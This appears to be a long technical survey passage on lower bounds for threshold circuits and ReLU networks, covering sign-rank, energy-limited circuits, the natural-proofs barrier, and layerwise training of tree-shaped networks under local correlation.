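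If the conjecture is true, the spiky rank of disjointness is exponential in n. Any weighted sum of ReLU neurons that outputs exactly 1 for disjoint inputs and 0 for all others then needs exponentially many neurons. Proving this without the conjecture looks difficult. Even for sums of exact threshold gates, superpolynomial lower bounds have been an open problem for decades, according to *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (2025). A network that only has to get the sign right needs only n hidden AND gates to compute disjointness.

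## Can sign-rank bound networks with more than two layers?

A network with a second hidden layer can have high sign-rank even if its weights are small integers. The three-layer network for inner product mod 2 uses only weights of −1, 0 and 1, yet its table has exponential sign-rank. Exponential lower bounds for deeper networks therefore need an extra restriction. One restriction requires all first-layer neurons to rank the inputs in the same order, and another limits how many gates can output 1 at the same time. Without such restrictions, nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound for three layers of threshold gates, and there is evidence that the usual kind of proof cannot give one for four or more layers.

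### How a second hidden layer raises the rank

A neuron in a second hidden layer sums the first layer's tables, as the output neuron of a two-layer network does, but then applies its activation to every entry of the sum. This can turn a low-rank table into one of rank close to 2^n.

In the network for inner product, first-layer gate i outputs 1 when xᵢ and yᵢ are both 1, so its table has rank 1. The sum of these n tables counts the matches and has rank n. The first gate of the second layer outputs 1 when there is at least one match. In its table, the row for x = 0 is all zeros and the other rows are linearly independent, so the rank is 2^n − 1. For n = 20, this single gate, with weights of 1, raises the rank from 20 to 1,048,575.

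The table for each second-layer gate still has sign-rank at most n + 1, because the gate only compares the number of matches with a fixed number. But sign-rank is not subadditive, and the output gate combines n of these tables into one with sign-rank at least 2^(n/2).

Even two neurons in the second layer can be enough. Bun and Juvekar's function tests whether two inner products of integer vectors are both positive. The vectors have d coordinates of about d bits each, so n is of order d². In binary, each inner product is a sum of terms, each the product of one of Alice's bits, one of Bob's bits and a power of two. A first layer of about n^1.5 AND gates computes the products of bits, two threshold gates test the two sums, and the output gate takes the AND. A THR∘MAJ circuit of polynomial size can test either inner product alone, but testing both together requires size 2^Ω(√n). If the second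 layer had only one threshold gate, the network could do no more than a two-layer network.

### First-layer neurons that agree on an order

Mukherjee and Basu (2017), in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates*, proved an exponential lower bound that also covers deep networks. The hidden neurons are ReLUs, and the output neuron takes the sign. The first-layer weights must be integers of absolute value at most B, but all later weights can be any real numbers. There must also be a single order of the 2^n strings x along which the sum ⟨w, x⟩ never decreases for any first-layer neuron. The same must hold for y, possibly with a different order, as Mukherjee's thesis, *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), makes explicit.

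With two bits, three neurons might compute these sums:

| x | 2x₁ + x₂ | 5x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + 2x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −− | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| −+ | −1 | −4 | 1 |
| +− | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| ++ | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The first two sums increase from top to bottom, so these neurons can be in the same network. The third sum falls from 1 to −1 between the second and third rows. Reordering the rows doesn't help, because the first neuron gives −+ a smaller sum than +− and the third gives it a larger one. Equal sums are allowed, so a neuron with the sum x₁ + x₂ could be in a network with either the first two neurons or the third.

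For longer strings, the condition forces all first-layer neurons to agree on the sign of each bit's weight, unless the weight is 0. Apart from ties, they must also agree on which bits have the larger weights. Suppose the common order is the usual order of binary numbers. A neuron that gives the j-th bit a positive weight must then give the first bit a weight of at least 2^(j−2), because moving from 0111 to 1000 must not lower the sum. If B = 10, every neuron must give weight 0 to every bit of x after the fifth.

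The network for inner product violates the condition immediately. Its first gate reads x₁ and ignores x₂, while its second gate does the reverse.

### From blocks to rows

Mukherjee and Basu sort the rows of every table by the common order of x and the columns by the common order of y. A single first-layer neuron then has a table made of constant blocks, with at most nB + 1 groups of consecutive rows and as many groups of columns. Dividing the rows into D groups takes D − 1 cuts. If a second-layer neuron adds up k₁ such tables, the sum has at most k₁(D − 1) cuts, and applying the ReLU to each entry adds none. Repeating this for every layer gives a number of row groups of order

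k₁k₂⋯k_(d−1) · nB,

where kᵢ is the number of neurons in hidden layer i and d is the depth, counting the output layer. The number of blocks is the square of this, and Mukherjee and Basu use that square as their bound on the sign-rank.

They apply the bound to the list of equality tests by Chattopadhyay and Mande, whose sign-rank is 2^Ω(n^(1/4)). A product of d − 1 widths can be large while each width is modest, so their theorem requires a size of at least

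(d − 1) · (2^(n^(1/8))/(nB))^(1/(d−1)),

up to a constant factor. This remains exponential in a power of n for depths up to n^ξ, where ξ is any constant below 1/8. They knew of no earlier exponential bound for threshold circuits of arbitrary depth under any restriction on the weights.

The theorem's exponent of 1/8 is weaker than its proof gives. The square root of 2^(c·n^(1/4)) is 2^(c·n^(1/4)/2), so the power of n should still be 1/4. The printed proof ends with 2^(n^(1/8)), as if the square root applied to n^(1/4) itself. The theorem is still true for large n, since n^(1/8) eventually falls below any positive constant multiple of n^(1/4).

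A shorter argument gives much more. As x moves up the common order, each first-layer sum can increase at most nB times and never decreases. All k₁ sums together therefore change at most k₁nB times, so they distinguish at most

1 + k₁nB

groups of strings x. Two strings in the same group produce the same first-layer outputs for every y, and later layers see nothing else. The function's table thus has at most 1 + k₁nB distinct rows, which limits its rank and its sign-rank at every depth. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with n = 100 and B = 1, this limit is 10,001, while the squared block count is about 10^12.

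The row count doesn't depend on the activation functions, the weights on y or the widths of the later layers. It also makes sign-rank unnecessary, because any function whose 2^n rows are all different needs at least (2^n − 1)/(nB) first-layer neurons. Greater-than and equality have all rows different, although their sign-ranks are 2 and 3. The function that tests whether x and y have a 1 in the same position also has all rows different. With n = 20 and B = 1, this function needs at least 52,429 first-layer neurons under the common-order condition, but 20 AND gates are enough without that condition.

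Chattopadhyay and Mande's function has no repeated rows either. For 64 blocks of 10 bits, n is 640, and a network with B = 1 and a common order needs about 7 × 10^189 first-layer neurons, however deep it is. Without the common order, three layers and 1,345 gates are enough, even with first-layer weights of only −1, 0 and 1. For each of the 640 positions, one first-layer gate tests whether both bits are 1 and another tests whether both are 0. Each of 64 second-layer gates checks that all 10 positions in its block agree, and the output gate finds the last matching block.

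Mukherjee and Basu found it somewhat surprising that restricting only the bottom layer could weaken a deep network exponentially. The row count shows that the common order causes this weakness. Without it, k₁ sums with nB + 1 values each can take up to (nB + 1)^k₁ combinations of values. The argument then proves only that a function with 2^n different rows needs at least about n/log₂(nB + 1) first-layer neurons, or 16 for n = 100 and B = 1.

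### Networks with few active gates

Uchizawa and Abe restrict a threshold circuit's activity instead of the order of its sums. The energy e of a circuit is the largest number of gates that output 1 on any input, including the output gate. The motivation comes from the brain, where a firing neuron uses a lot of energy and only a small share of neurons can be active at once. For a circuit with s gates, depth d, energy e ≥ 10 and integer weights of absolute value at most B, Uchizawa and Abe proved that

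log₂(rank) ≤ ed(log₂ s + log₂ B + log₂ n).

Here, "rank" means the ordinary rank of the function's 0/1 table. Sign-rank is never much larger than ordinary rank, so the same expression essentially bounds sign-rank from above too. But ordinary rank gives lower bounds for many more functions, including equality.

The proof groups the inputs by which gates are active. Since at most e − 1 gates are active besides the output gate, there are at most (3s/(e − 1))^(e−1) possible sets of active gates. Each set that makes the output 1 has a 0/1 table marking the inputs on which exactly those gates are active, and the function's table is the sum of these tables.

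Once we fix which gates in the lower layers are active, they contribute a constant to the weighted sum of any later gate, which then behaves like a first-layer gate with a shifted threshold. The table for "all gates in T are active" has rank at most (2nB + 1)^|T|, where |T| is the number of gates in T. Inclusion–exclusion turns these tables into one for "exactly these gates are active in this layer". Multiplying the tables of all d layers entry by entry gives the table for the whole set of active gates. The rank of this product is at most the product of the ranks, which is why d appears as a factor in the logarithm.

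Uchizawa and Abe define rank over the field with two elements, where the table of inner product has rank only n. But every step of the proof also works for real matrices, and the real rank of that table is 2^n − 1. Equality has rank 2^n, and the test for a common 1 has rank 2^n − 1. For all three functions, the inequality gives, up to a negligible correction,

s ≥ 2^(n/(ed))/(nB).

If the depth d and the energy e are both n^(1/3), the exponent n/(ed) is also n^(1/3), so the circuit needs 2^Ω(n^(1/3)) gates as long as B is 2^o(n^(1/3)). For a million bits in each half, depth 100, energy 100 and B = 1,000, the lower bound is about 1.3 × 10^21 gates.

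An earlier theorem by Uchizawa and Takimoto gives a lower bound of 2^Ω(n/e^d) on size for functions such as inner product, with no limit on the weights. In the example, e^d is 10^200, so that theorem gives no useful bound. But the new bound is useless for the ordinary three-layer network for inner product. When all the bits are 1, every gate in both hidden layers is active, so the energy is at least 2n and the exponent n/(ed) is at most 1/6.

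The inequality is nearly the best possible for the function that tests whether x and y have a 1 in the same position. Uchizawa and Abe split the n positions into (e − 1)(d − 1) blocks and assign e − 1 blocks to each hidden layer. For every non-empty set S of positions in a block, one gate checks that the ones of x in that block are exactly S and that y has a 1 somewhere in S. At most one gate per block can be active. Every gate also has large negative weights from all earlier layers, so once a gate in one layer is active, all gates in later layers are inactive. For n = 10,000 and e = d = 11, this construction uses about 10^32 gates, while the theorem shows that more than 10^16 are necessary.

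Depth matters in this construction because gates in every layer read the input directly. In a strictly layered network, only the first layer does so, and the factor d disappears. Suppose at most q of the k₁ first-layer gates are ever active together. The final output depends only on the first-layer outputs, so we can write it as a weighted sum of products of those outputs. Any product of more than q outputs is always 0. Each remaining product has a table of rank at most (nB + 1)^q, so

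rank ≤ (3k₁(nB + 1)/q)^q

at every depth. With n equal to a million, q = 100 and B = 1,000, the first layer needs more than 10^3000 gates to compute equality.

### Rounded ReLUs and sigmoids

Uchizawa and Abe extend their theorem to networks that store weights and activations as b-bit numbers. Energy here is the largest number of neurons with a non-zero output on any input. They require the rounded activation to be 0 on some interval and non-zero everywhere else. A ReLU is 0 when its sum is at most 0, while a sigmoid is never exactly 0 but rounds to 0 when its sum is low enough. With 8 bits, they place the sigmoid's cutoff at ln(1/255), so the neuron outputs 0 when its sum is below about −5.5.

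For these networks,

log₂(rank) = O(ed(log s + log w + log n)³),

where w = 2^(2b) takes the place of the weight bound. The cube comes from replacing each neuron with threshold gates that carry out a binary search, as Uchizawa and Abe show in the full version of their paper. A neuron's sum can take on the order of (s + n)w values, so the search needs that many gates. For any particular input, though, only about log((s + n)w) of them lie on the path to the correct value. The simulation therefore multiplies both the depth and the energy by a logarithm, and the original theorem supplies the third.

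This weakens the lower bound considerably. With depth and energy n^(1/3), it falls from 2^Ω(n^(1/3)) to 2^Ω(n^(1/9)), provided w is small enough.

### The natural-proofs barrier

Without a common order or a limit on energy, strong lower bounds are known only for networks with up to two layers. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, no superpolynomial lower bound is known for three-layer threshold circuits, even if all weights are polynomially bounded integers. The best known lower bound on the number of gates, from Kane and Williams, is of order n^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors.

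For four or more layers, a theorem by Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich from the 1990s helps explain the lack of progress. They call a lower-bound proof natural if it relies on a property of functions with three features:

- A noticeable fraction of all functions have the property.
- An algorithm can check it in time polynomial in the size of the function's table.
- No function with small circuits of the given kind has it.

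Forster's method gives a natural proof against THR∘MAJ. The proof uses the property that the N by N sign table has spectral norm at most 3√N. Most random tables have this property, since their norm is about 2√N. A computer can check it in time polynomial in N. By Forster's theorem, a table with this property has sign-rank at least √N/3, so its function has no small THR∘MAJ circuit.

A natural proof against a class of circuits also breaks any pseudorandom functions in that class. A short secret key selects such a function, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a random one. The proof gives a test that computes a function's whole truth table and checks whether it has the property the proof uses. A random function has this property with noticeable probability, while a function in the class never does. If the class contains pseudorandom functions that withstand tests that run this long,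 no natural proof can work against it.

Moni Naor and Omer Reingold, and separately Matthias Krause and Stefan Lucks, built candidates for such functions from threshold circuits of depth 4 with polynomial size and weights. If those candidates are secure, no natural proof can show that an explicit function lacks polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 4 or more. Nobody has proved that they are secure, and the barrier does not rule out other kinds of proof. It also does not cover depth 3, because nobody has found suitable candidates there.

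### From threshold circuits to ReLU networks

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, proved that a barrier about Boolean circuits usually also applies to networks with real inputs and outputs. If polynomial-size ReLU networks of some constant depth k′ can approximate a function that those of a smaller depth k ≥ 4 cannot, then some Boolean function has polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 3k′ + 1 but none of depth k − 2.

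Approximation here means a mean squared error below any chosen inverse polynomial. The theorem applies when the function's values are not extremely large and the inputs lie on a grid or follow a reasonably spread-out continuous distribution.

The proof converts the depth-k′ network into one with small weights. The first layer writes the inputs in binary, a threshold circuit of depth 3k′ + 1 carries out the network's additions and multiplications on bits, and the last layer turns the result back into a real number. If a threshold circuit of depth k − 2 could do the bit arithmetic, the whole network would have depth k, contrary to the assumption.

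The consequences for separating depth k from a larger constant depth are:

| ReLU depth k | Would also separate threshold circuits of depth | Status of that problem |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, with unrestricted weights | open |
| 5 | 3 | open |
| 6 or more | k − 2, which is at least 4 | open, with a natural-proofs barrier |

If all weights must be polynomially bounded, the row for k = 4 is no obstacle, because inner product already separates two-layer from three-layer threshold circuits with such weights. The theorem does not cover separating depth-3 ReLU networks from deeper ones, so Vardi and Shamir leave that case open.

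For Boolean functions, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* gives a more direct reduction. Two ReLU neurons can replace a threshold gate, so a threshold circuit becomes a ReLU network of at most twice the depth. If polynomial-width ReLU networks of any constant depth cannot compute some explicit Boolean function, even with weights of polynomially many bits, then polynomial-size threshold circuits of any constant depth cannot compute it either. Finding an explicit function that these circuits cannot compute is a central open problem.

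Ryan Williams's method of deriving lower bounds from fast algorithms is one way around the barrier. *Separating Circuits* (2021) explains that the method works with a short description of the circuit instead of the function's whole truth table, and does not need a property that many functions share. Another way is to require exact real outputs. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* proves a bound at every depth under this requirement. The bound depends on infinite precision, since threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute polynomially many bits of the same outputs.

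## Can a deep network be trained to compute what a shallow one cannot express?

A depth separation shows that a small deep network exists, but not that training would find it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tried to prove both for one function, Razborov and Sherstov's AND of ORs of ANDs. They showed that gradient descent can train a deep network to compute it exactly if the network starts with the right wiring and the examples come from a suitable distribution.

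### A network shaped like its target

The target is a full binary tree of gates with M = 2^d input bits, each 1 (true) or −1 (false). The tree has d levels and M − 1 gates, and each gate computes some function of two bits. If the input is two halves of n bits each, M is 2n. Razborov and Sherstov's function has this form whenever m is a power of 2. For m = 8, it has 1,024 input bits and ten levels. The top three levels are ANDs, the next six are ORs, and the bottom level is ANDs that read the input.

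The network replaces every gate with a small subnetwork, which Malach and Shalev-Shwartz call a neural gate. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and an output clipped to [−1, 1]. Its output weights are fixed random signs, so training changes only the hidden weights. Four hidden neurons with suitable output signs can compute any gate, but because the signs are random, the proof uses more neurons to make it likely that suitable signs are among them. For M = 1,024 and a 1% chance of failure, that takes 51 neurons per neural gate.

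The algorithm trains the network one level at a time, from the bottom up. At each level, it averages the outputs of all neural gates and treats the average as a prediction of the label y, which is 1 or −1. It runs gradient descent on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · prediction), plus a small penalty. It then freezes the level and uses its outputs as inputs to the next.

### Four averages at every gate

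Because the prediction lies between −1 and 1, the hinge loss is 1 − y · prediction. This loss is linear in each neural gate's output, so the gates in a level train independently.

Once the levels below have finished training, a neural gate receives only four different inputs: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Any two of these patterns are either perpendicular or opposite, so a ReLU neuron can change its response to one pattern without changing its response to the others. The neural gate therefore behaves like a table with four entries. Gradient descent pushes an entry up to 1 if the average label of the examples with that pattern is above a cutoff, and down to −1 otherwise. The penalty sets the cutoff slightly above the average label of all examples.

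This produces the right gate if the target and the distribution satisfy a condition called local correlation. For some Δ > 0, the output z of every gate, and every input bit, must satisfy

|average of z · y| > |average of y| + Δ.

Either z or its negation must predict the label better than a constant guess. Gates that cannot affect the final output are exempt.

If an OR gate's output correlates positively with the label, the three input patterns that make it output 1 have an average label above the cutoff, and the fourth, (−1, −1), has an average below it. The neural gate therefore learns the truth table 1, 1, 1, −1, which is OR. If the correlation is negative, the neural gate learns the negation of OR, and the next level adapts to the reversed signs. The root's output is the label, so the correlation there is 1 and the final answer has the right sign.

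The argument also assumes that a gate's two inputs contain no information about the label beyond what its output contains, which is always true when the input bits are independent. Finally, every pattern that occurs at a gate must have probability at least some ε. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the trained network then makes no errors at all, with probability at least 1 − δ, if it has more than

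(2^11/(ε²Δ²)) · ln(8Md/δ)

examples.

### Why parity fails on uniform inputs

Suppose the target is the parity of k of the M bits, written as the product of their ±1 values. A gate in the tree computes the product of some of these k bits. Multiplying its output by the label cancels those bits and leaves the product of the other r. If each bit is independently 1 with probability p, the correlation between the gate's output and the label is (2p − 1)^r.

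For uniform inputs, p is 1/2, so the correlation is 0 at every gate below the root. All four patterns then have the same average label, and the neural gate learns a constant.

A slight bias in the inputs changes this. With k = 5 and p = 0.6, each relevant bit has correlation 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, while the average label is only 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested this case on 128-bit inputs with an ordinary two-layer network of 128 ReLU neurons. Training failed completely on uniform inputs but reached perfect accuracy on the biased ones.

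A different architecture would not help with uniform inputs if the relevant bits are unknown. Gradient methods with a little noise are statistical-query algorithms, which learn about the data only through approximate averages over examples. These algorithms need M^Ω(log M) steps to learn even parities of log M unknown bits, although parity has sign-rank 1 and a small two-layer network can compute it.

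### Sampling from the label downward

Razborov and Sherstov's function also violates local correlation on uniform inputs, but for a different reason. It outputs "yes" on almost all of them, so nothing predicts the label better than a constant guess. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz therefore construct a distribution from the circuit itself.

They first choose the label with a fair coin and make it the required output of the root. They then draw the root's two inputs uniformly from the patterns that give this output, and these inputs become the required outputs of the two gates below. They repeat this at each gate down to the input bits. For an OR gate, three patterns give 1 and only (−1, −1) gives −1.

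To find the correlation at each level, let z be a gate's output and x one of its inputs.

- For an OR gate, x is 1 with probability 2/3 if z = 1, and never if z = −1. The probability that x = 1 is therefore 2/3 of the probability that z = 1.
- For an AND gate, x is always 1 if z = 1, and is 1 with probability 1/3 if z = −1. The probability that x = 1 is therefore 1/3 plus 2/3 of the probability that z = 1.

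In both cases, the difference between the probability that x = 1 in "yes" examples and in "no" examples is 2/3 of the same difference for z. Negating a gate only reverses the sign of the difference. The difference is 1 at the root, so its absolute value i levels below is (2/3)^i. Because the labels are balanced, this difference is also the correlation with the label.

The input bits have the smallest correlation,

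(2/3)^d = M^(log₂(2/3)) ≈ M^(−0.585).

For M = 1,024 the correlation is 0.017, so a single bit predicts the label correctly 50.9% of the time. The correlation shrinks only polynomially in M because the tree's depth is logarithmic in M.

The number of examples in the guarantee is also polynomial, but very large. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz take ε = 1/M², which gives about 10^20 examples for M = 1,024 and δ = 1%. The rarest pattern has probability at least (2/3)^d/4, and using this value for ε lowers the number to about 6 × 10^12.

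The construction does not work for parity gates. For either output of a parity gate, each input is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so all correlation with the label disappears below the gate.

### Corollary 13 and its exponent

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz show in Corollary 13 that there is a family of distributions for which layerwise training finds, in polynomial time and with high probability, a network that is correct with margin 1. For at least one of these distributions, a two-layer ReLU network with bounded weights and a constant margin needs 2^Ω(n) neurons. They knew of no earlier result that combined efficient learning by a deep network with a lower bound on shallow ones.

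Their proof relies on the lower bound of 2^Ω(m), where m = n^(1/3), so it supports only 2^Ω(n^(1/3)), not 2^Ω(n). For Razborov and Sherstov's function, a lower bound of 2^Ω(n) is false, because the two-layer network computes it with m^(2m) AND gates, which is only 2^O(n^(1/3) log n). For m = 8 and n = 512, that is 2^48 gates.

A different function, inner product mod 2 with n a power of 2, does achieve the printed exponent. Its tree has one level of ANDs below several levels of parity gates. Let each input bit independently be true with probability 1 − 1/n. On average, x and y are then not both true in about two positions, and the average label is about e^(−4) ≈ 0.018 in absolute value. Each input bit's correlation with the label is larger than this by a factor of about 1 + 2/n, and each gate's correlation is larger still. Local correlation therefore holds with Δ ≈ 0.036/n, and Malach and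 Shalev-Shwartz's theorem for independent bits guarantees exact learning from polynomially many examples. The rounding bound for real weights implies that a two-layer network needs 2^Ω(n) neurons to compute the same function.

### Small networks that are almost always right

Both distributions give every input a positive probability, so a network with zero error under either one must be correct on every input. The lower bound for shallow networks holds only under this condition, so a shallow network that is wrong on rare inputs need not be large.

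In the inner-product example, a position that is not a match nearly always has exactly one false bit, so the parity of the number of false bits is almost always the right answer. For n = 1,024, a two-layer network can compute this parity with 12 hidden threshold gates that test whether at least 1, 2, …, 12 bits are false. This network is correct on about 99.9% of inputs, although exact computation with bounded weights and a constant margin takes exponentially many neurons.

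The gap is smaller for Razborov and Sherstov's function. With m = 8 and inputs sampled by choosing the label first, "yes" inputs average 45 matches and "no" inputs average 32. A two-layer network with 512 AND gates can count the matches and compare the total with 38, which gives the right answer nearly three quarters of the time.

### The published version

The NeurIPS 2020 version, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's *The Implications of Local Correlation on Learning Some Deep Functions*, does not contain Corollary 13 or any other material on sign-rank. It keeps the learning theorems and presents them as a way to get from slightly better than chance to perfect accuracy.

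They also report experiments on whether natural images have local correlations. A linear classifier that sees only a 3 × 3 patch of each image is right 18% to 21% of the time on CIFAR, where chance is 10%. On ImageNet, the correct class is among its five best guesses 1.2% to 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. Linear classifiers also beat chance when they read the features at a single position inside a trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, even in layers close to the input. The patch results are direct evidence of correlation in the data, but the ResNet results are weaker evidence because that network had already been trained to predict the labels.

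The theorems still assume that the learner knows the tree and lacks only the function of each gate. Someone who knows the tree could tabulate the four averages at each gate without a neural network. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *The Implications of Local Correlation on Learning Some Deep Functions* (2020), one reviewer considered the known tree unnatural and pointed to a 1994 paper by Robert Schapire, whose algorithm also starts from correlations between input bits and the label but learns the shape of the tree as well. Other reviewers questioned the relevance of tree circuits to practical networks and noted that practitioners rarely train layer by layer.

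### When shallow networks cannot beat guessing

Local correlation implies that a single input bit predicts the label slightly better than chance. The functions in these learning theorems are therefore hard for shallow networks to compute exactly, but not hard to approximate weakly. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved that, for several kinds of training, deep networks cannot learn functions that shallow networks cannot even weakly approximate.

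A class of networks weakly approximates a target if some network in it has hinge loss at most 1 − 1/poly(n). A network that always outputs 0 has loss 1, so weak approximation requires improving on it by only 1/poly(n).

Their first theorem assumes that inputs are distributed uniformly over a cube of fixed dimension. It shows that if three-layer networks of a certain superpolynomial width cannot weakly approximate the target, gradient descent cannot learn it in polynomially many steps, however deep the trained network is. The gradient with respect to a weight depends on the correlation between the target and the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. Under standard initialization, this derivative changes only gradually with the input, so a wide three-layer network can approximate it. If no such network correlates with the target, the derivative doesn't either, so all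 the gradients are close to zero and the weights hardly move.

The theorem assumes smooth activations and exact gradients over the whole distribution, and the width of the three-layer networks grows exponentially with the dimension. It does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a few sampled examples. With one example per update, stochastic gradient descent can simulate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, so proving a similar theorem for it would require unproved assumptions from complexity theory.

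A second theorem shows that statistical-query algorithms can weakly learn a class of functions if and only if every function in the class can be weakly approximated by a weighted sum of moderate size, using features from one fixed list of polynomial length. Sign-rank also counts features, but it requires the weighted sum to have the right sign on every input.

Malach and colleagues apply this to inner product mod 2 restricted to an unknown set of positions. A three-layer network can compute every function in this class. Under uniform inputs, the correlation between the functions for two sets is 2^(−r), where r is the number of positions in exactly one of the sets. There are 2^(n/12) sets that pairwise differ in at least n/4 positions, so the class contains exponentially many nearly uncorrelated functions. A statistical query can distinguish only a few of them from random labels, so no efficient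 statistical-query algorithm can learn the class, even weakly.

They also show that two-layer networks of polynomial size cannot weakly approximate inner product on uniform inputs. The covering of a threshold gate's table by n + 1 blocky matrices gives a short proof for networks with bounded weights. The spectral norm limits the correlation of each blocky matrix with inner product to 2^(−n/2), so a threshold gate's correlation is at most (n + 1)/2^(n/2). A ReLU neuron with weights of at most B is a stack of threshold gates with total height at most (2n + 1)B. If the output weights are also at most B, then k neurons can lower the hinge loss below 1 by at most

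kB²(2n + 1)(n + 1)/2^(n/2),

apart from a negligible contribution from the output bias. For n = 100 and B = 10, reaching a loss of just 0.99 takes at least 5.5 million neurons. Unlike the sign-rank bound, this also rules out small networks that are wrong on many inputs, though it does require a limit on the output weights.

Malach and colleagues conjecture that the same link holds for two-layer networks in general, meaning that if polynomial-size two-layer networks cannot approximate a sufficiently rich class of functions, no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn it. The class has to be rich because an algorithm can learn any single function by always returning it.

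## How does this compare with other proofs that depth helps?

Most proofs that depth saves neurons do not use sign-rank, and most concern networks with real inputs. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) counts how often a network's output can rise and fall. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) compares the frequencies that two-layer and three-layer networks can produce. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) extends a lower bound for threshold circuits to approximation. *Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks* (Haase, Hertrich and Loho, 2023) relies on integer weights, as the sign-rank argument does, but uses a different property of them.

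Three more results appeared in 2026. In January, Safran's *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* bounded the width needed to compute the maximum of d numbers. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* gave a bound for exact computation on bits. In August, *Every Layer Counts* separated every fixed depth from the next.

In the table, L is the number of layers in the shallower network, counting the output layer.

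| Method | Inputs | Required accuracy | Weights of the shallow network | Layers separated | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-rank | bits | right sign on every input | small integers in the hidden layer | 2 from 3 | inner product mod 2 |
| Telgarsky | real | small average error, or mostly the right sign | any | L from 2L³ + 8 | very steep triangle wave |
| Eldan and Shamir | real | small squared error | any | 2 from 3 | oscillating function of the distance from the origin |
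| Safran and colleagues | real | small squared error | not exponentially large | 2 from 3 | inner product mod 2, moved into a ball |
| Haase and colleagues | real | exact | integers of any size, in every layer | each depth from the next, up to about log₂ d | maximum of d numbers |
| Safran | real | exact | any | L ≥ 3 from about log₂ d | maximum of d numbers |
| *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* | bits | exact real output | any | L from m + 1, for m bits | product of square roots of primes |
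| *Every Layer Counts*, first theorem | real | small squared error | any | L from L + 1, for every L ≥ 2 | many copies of a simple ridge |
| *Every Layer Counts*, second theorem | real | exact | any | 3 from 4 | slightly distorted pyramid |

The maximum is the most natural function in the list, since practical networks compute it in their pooling layers. Inner product mod 2 is easy to describe but, like parity, changes value when a single bit flips. The other functions were constructed mainly for use in proofs.

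### Approximating functions of real inputs

Telgarsky's function applies the triangle map repeatedly. This map rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as z goes from 1/2 to 1. Three ReLU neurons in two layers compute the map, and each further application doubles the number of peaks. With 20 applications, 60 neurons in 40 layers produce 524,288 peaks, and the output crosses the level 1/2 about a million times.

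Widening a single hidden layer is far less efficient, because each ReLU adds at most one bend. A two-layer network with k hidden neurons crosses the level 1/2 at most k + 1 times, so it needs at least 1,048,575 neurons to be on the correct side of 1/2 everywhere. With 262,000 neurons, it is on the wrong side throughout at least a quarter of the intervals between crossings. For deeper networks, the bound on crossings has the number of layers in the exponent and the number of neurons only in the base. Telgarsky therefore obtains, for every L, a function that a ReLU network with 3L³ + 12 neurons in 2L³ + 8 layers can compute, but that every ReLU network with L layers and at most 2^L neurons misses by at least 1/64 on average.

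This proof needs no limit on the weights, but the function is extremely steep, with a slope of about a million after 20 rounds. The difficulty also depends on the network receiving the input as one real number. At the point i/2^20, the output is 0 if i is even and 1 if i is odd, so a network that received the binary digits of i would only have to copy the last one. The result does not extend to Boolean circuits, and Vardi and Shamir point out that nobody has separated threshold circuits of constant depth from those of polynomial depth.

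Eldan and Shamir use a different limitation of two-layer networks. A hidden neuron's output changes only along the direction of its weight vector, so all the frequencies in its Fourier transform lie on one line through the origin. They measure the error under a probability distribution that thickens each line into a tube of fixed radius. The frequencies of a network with k hidden neurons then lie in k tubes. In high dimension d, each tube covers an exponentially small part of any large sphere, so the k tubes miss nearly all of the sphere unless k is exponential in d.

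"The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks" uses a function that depends only on the distance from the origin and oscillates quickly. Much of its Fourier mass lies far from the origin and is spread evenly over all directions, so a two-layer network needs width exponential in the input dimension d to bring the squared error below a constant. With three layers, a width of order d^(19/4) is enough. The first hidden layer approximates the squares of the coordinates, and the second applies a function of one variable to their sum.

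Like the rank argument, this proof uses only the fact that a neuron applies a function of one variable to a weighted sum. Each neuron can have its own activation, provided it grows no faster than a polynomial. The proof also allows threshold gates with unrestricted weights, where the sign-rank method fails. But the theorem concerns real inputs and squared error, so it does not settle the open problem about THR∘THR circuits.

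Eldan and Shamir's function and distribution are both rather artificial. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) reduces the problem to more natural functions, such as the indicator of a ball. Safran and colleagues also note that if we rescale Eldan and Shamir's function so that its slope is at most 1 and most of its inputs lie in the unit ball, the guaranteed error is only of order d^(−5).

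Safran and colleagues obtain a constant error under these conditions by starting from inner product mod 2. Suppose a two-layer network approximates this function well on average over all pairs of bit strings. To evaluate it at a particular pair (x, y), they draw random strings x′ and y′ and use the identity

⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨x + x′, y + y′⟩ + ⟨x′, y′⟩ + ⟨x + x′, y′⟩ + ⟨x′, y + y′⟩ (mod 2).

The four terms on the right add up to one inner product of strings four times as long, so one network for longer strings can evaluate them. Adding random pairs of bits with an even number of matches and shuffling the positions makes the input look almost uniformly random without changing the answer. The hidden weights can absorb these changes because flipping and reordering bits are linear operations.

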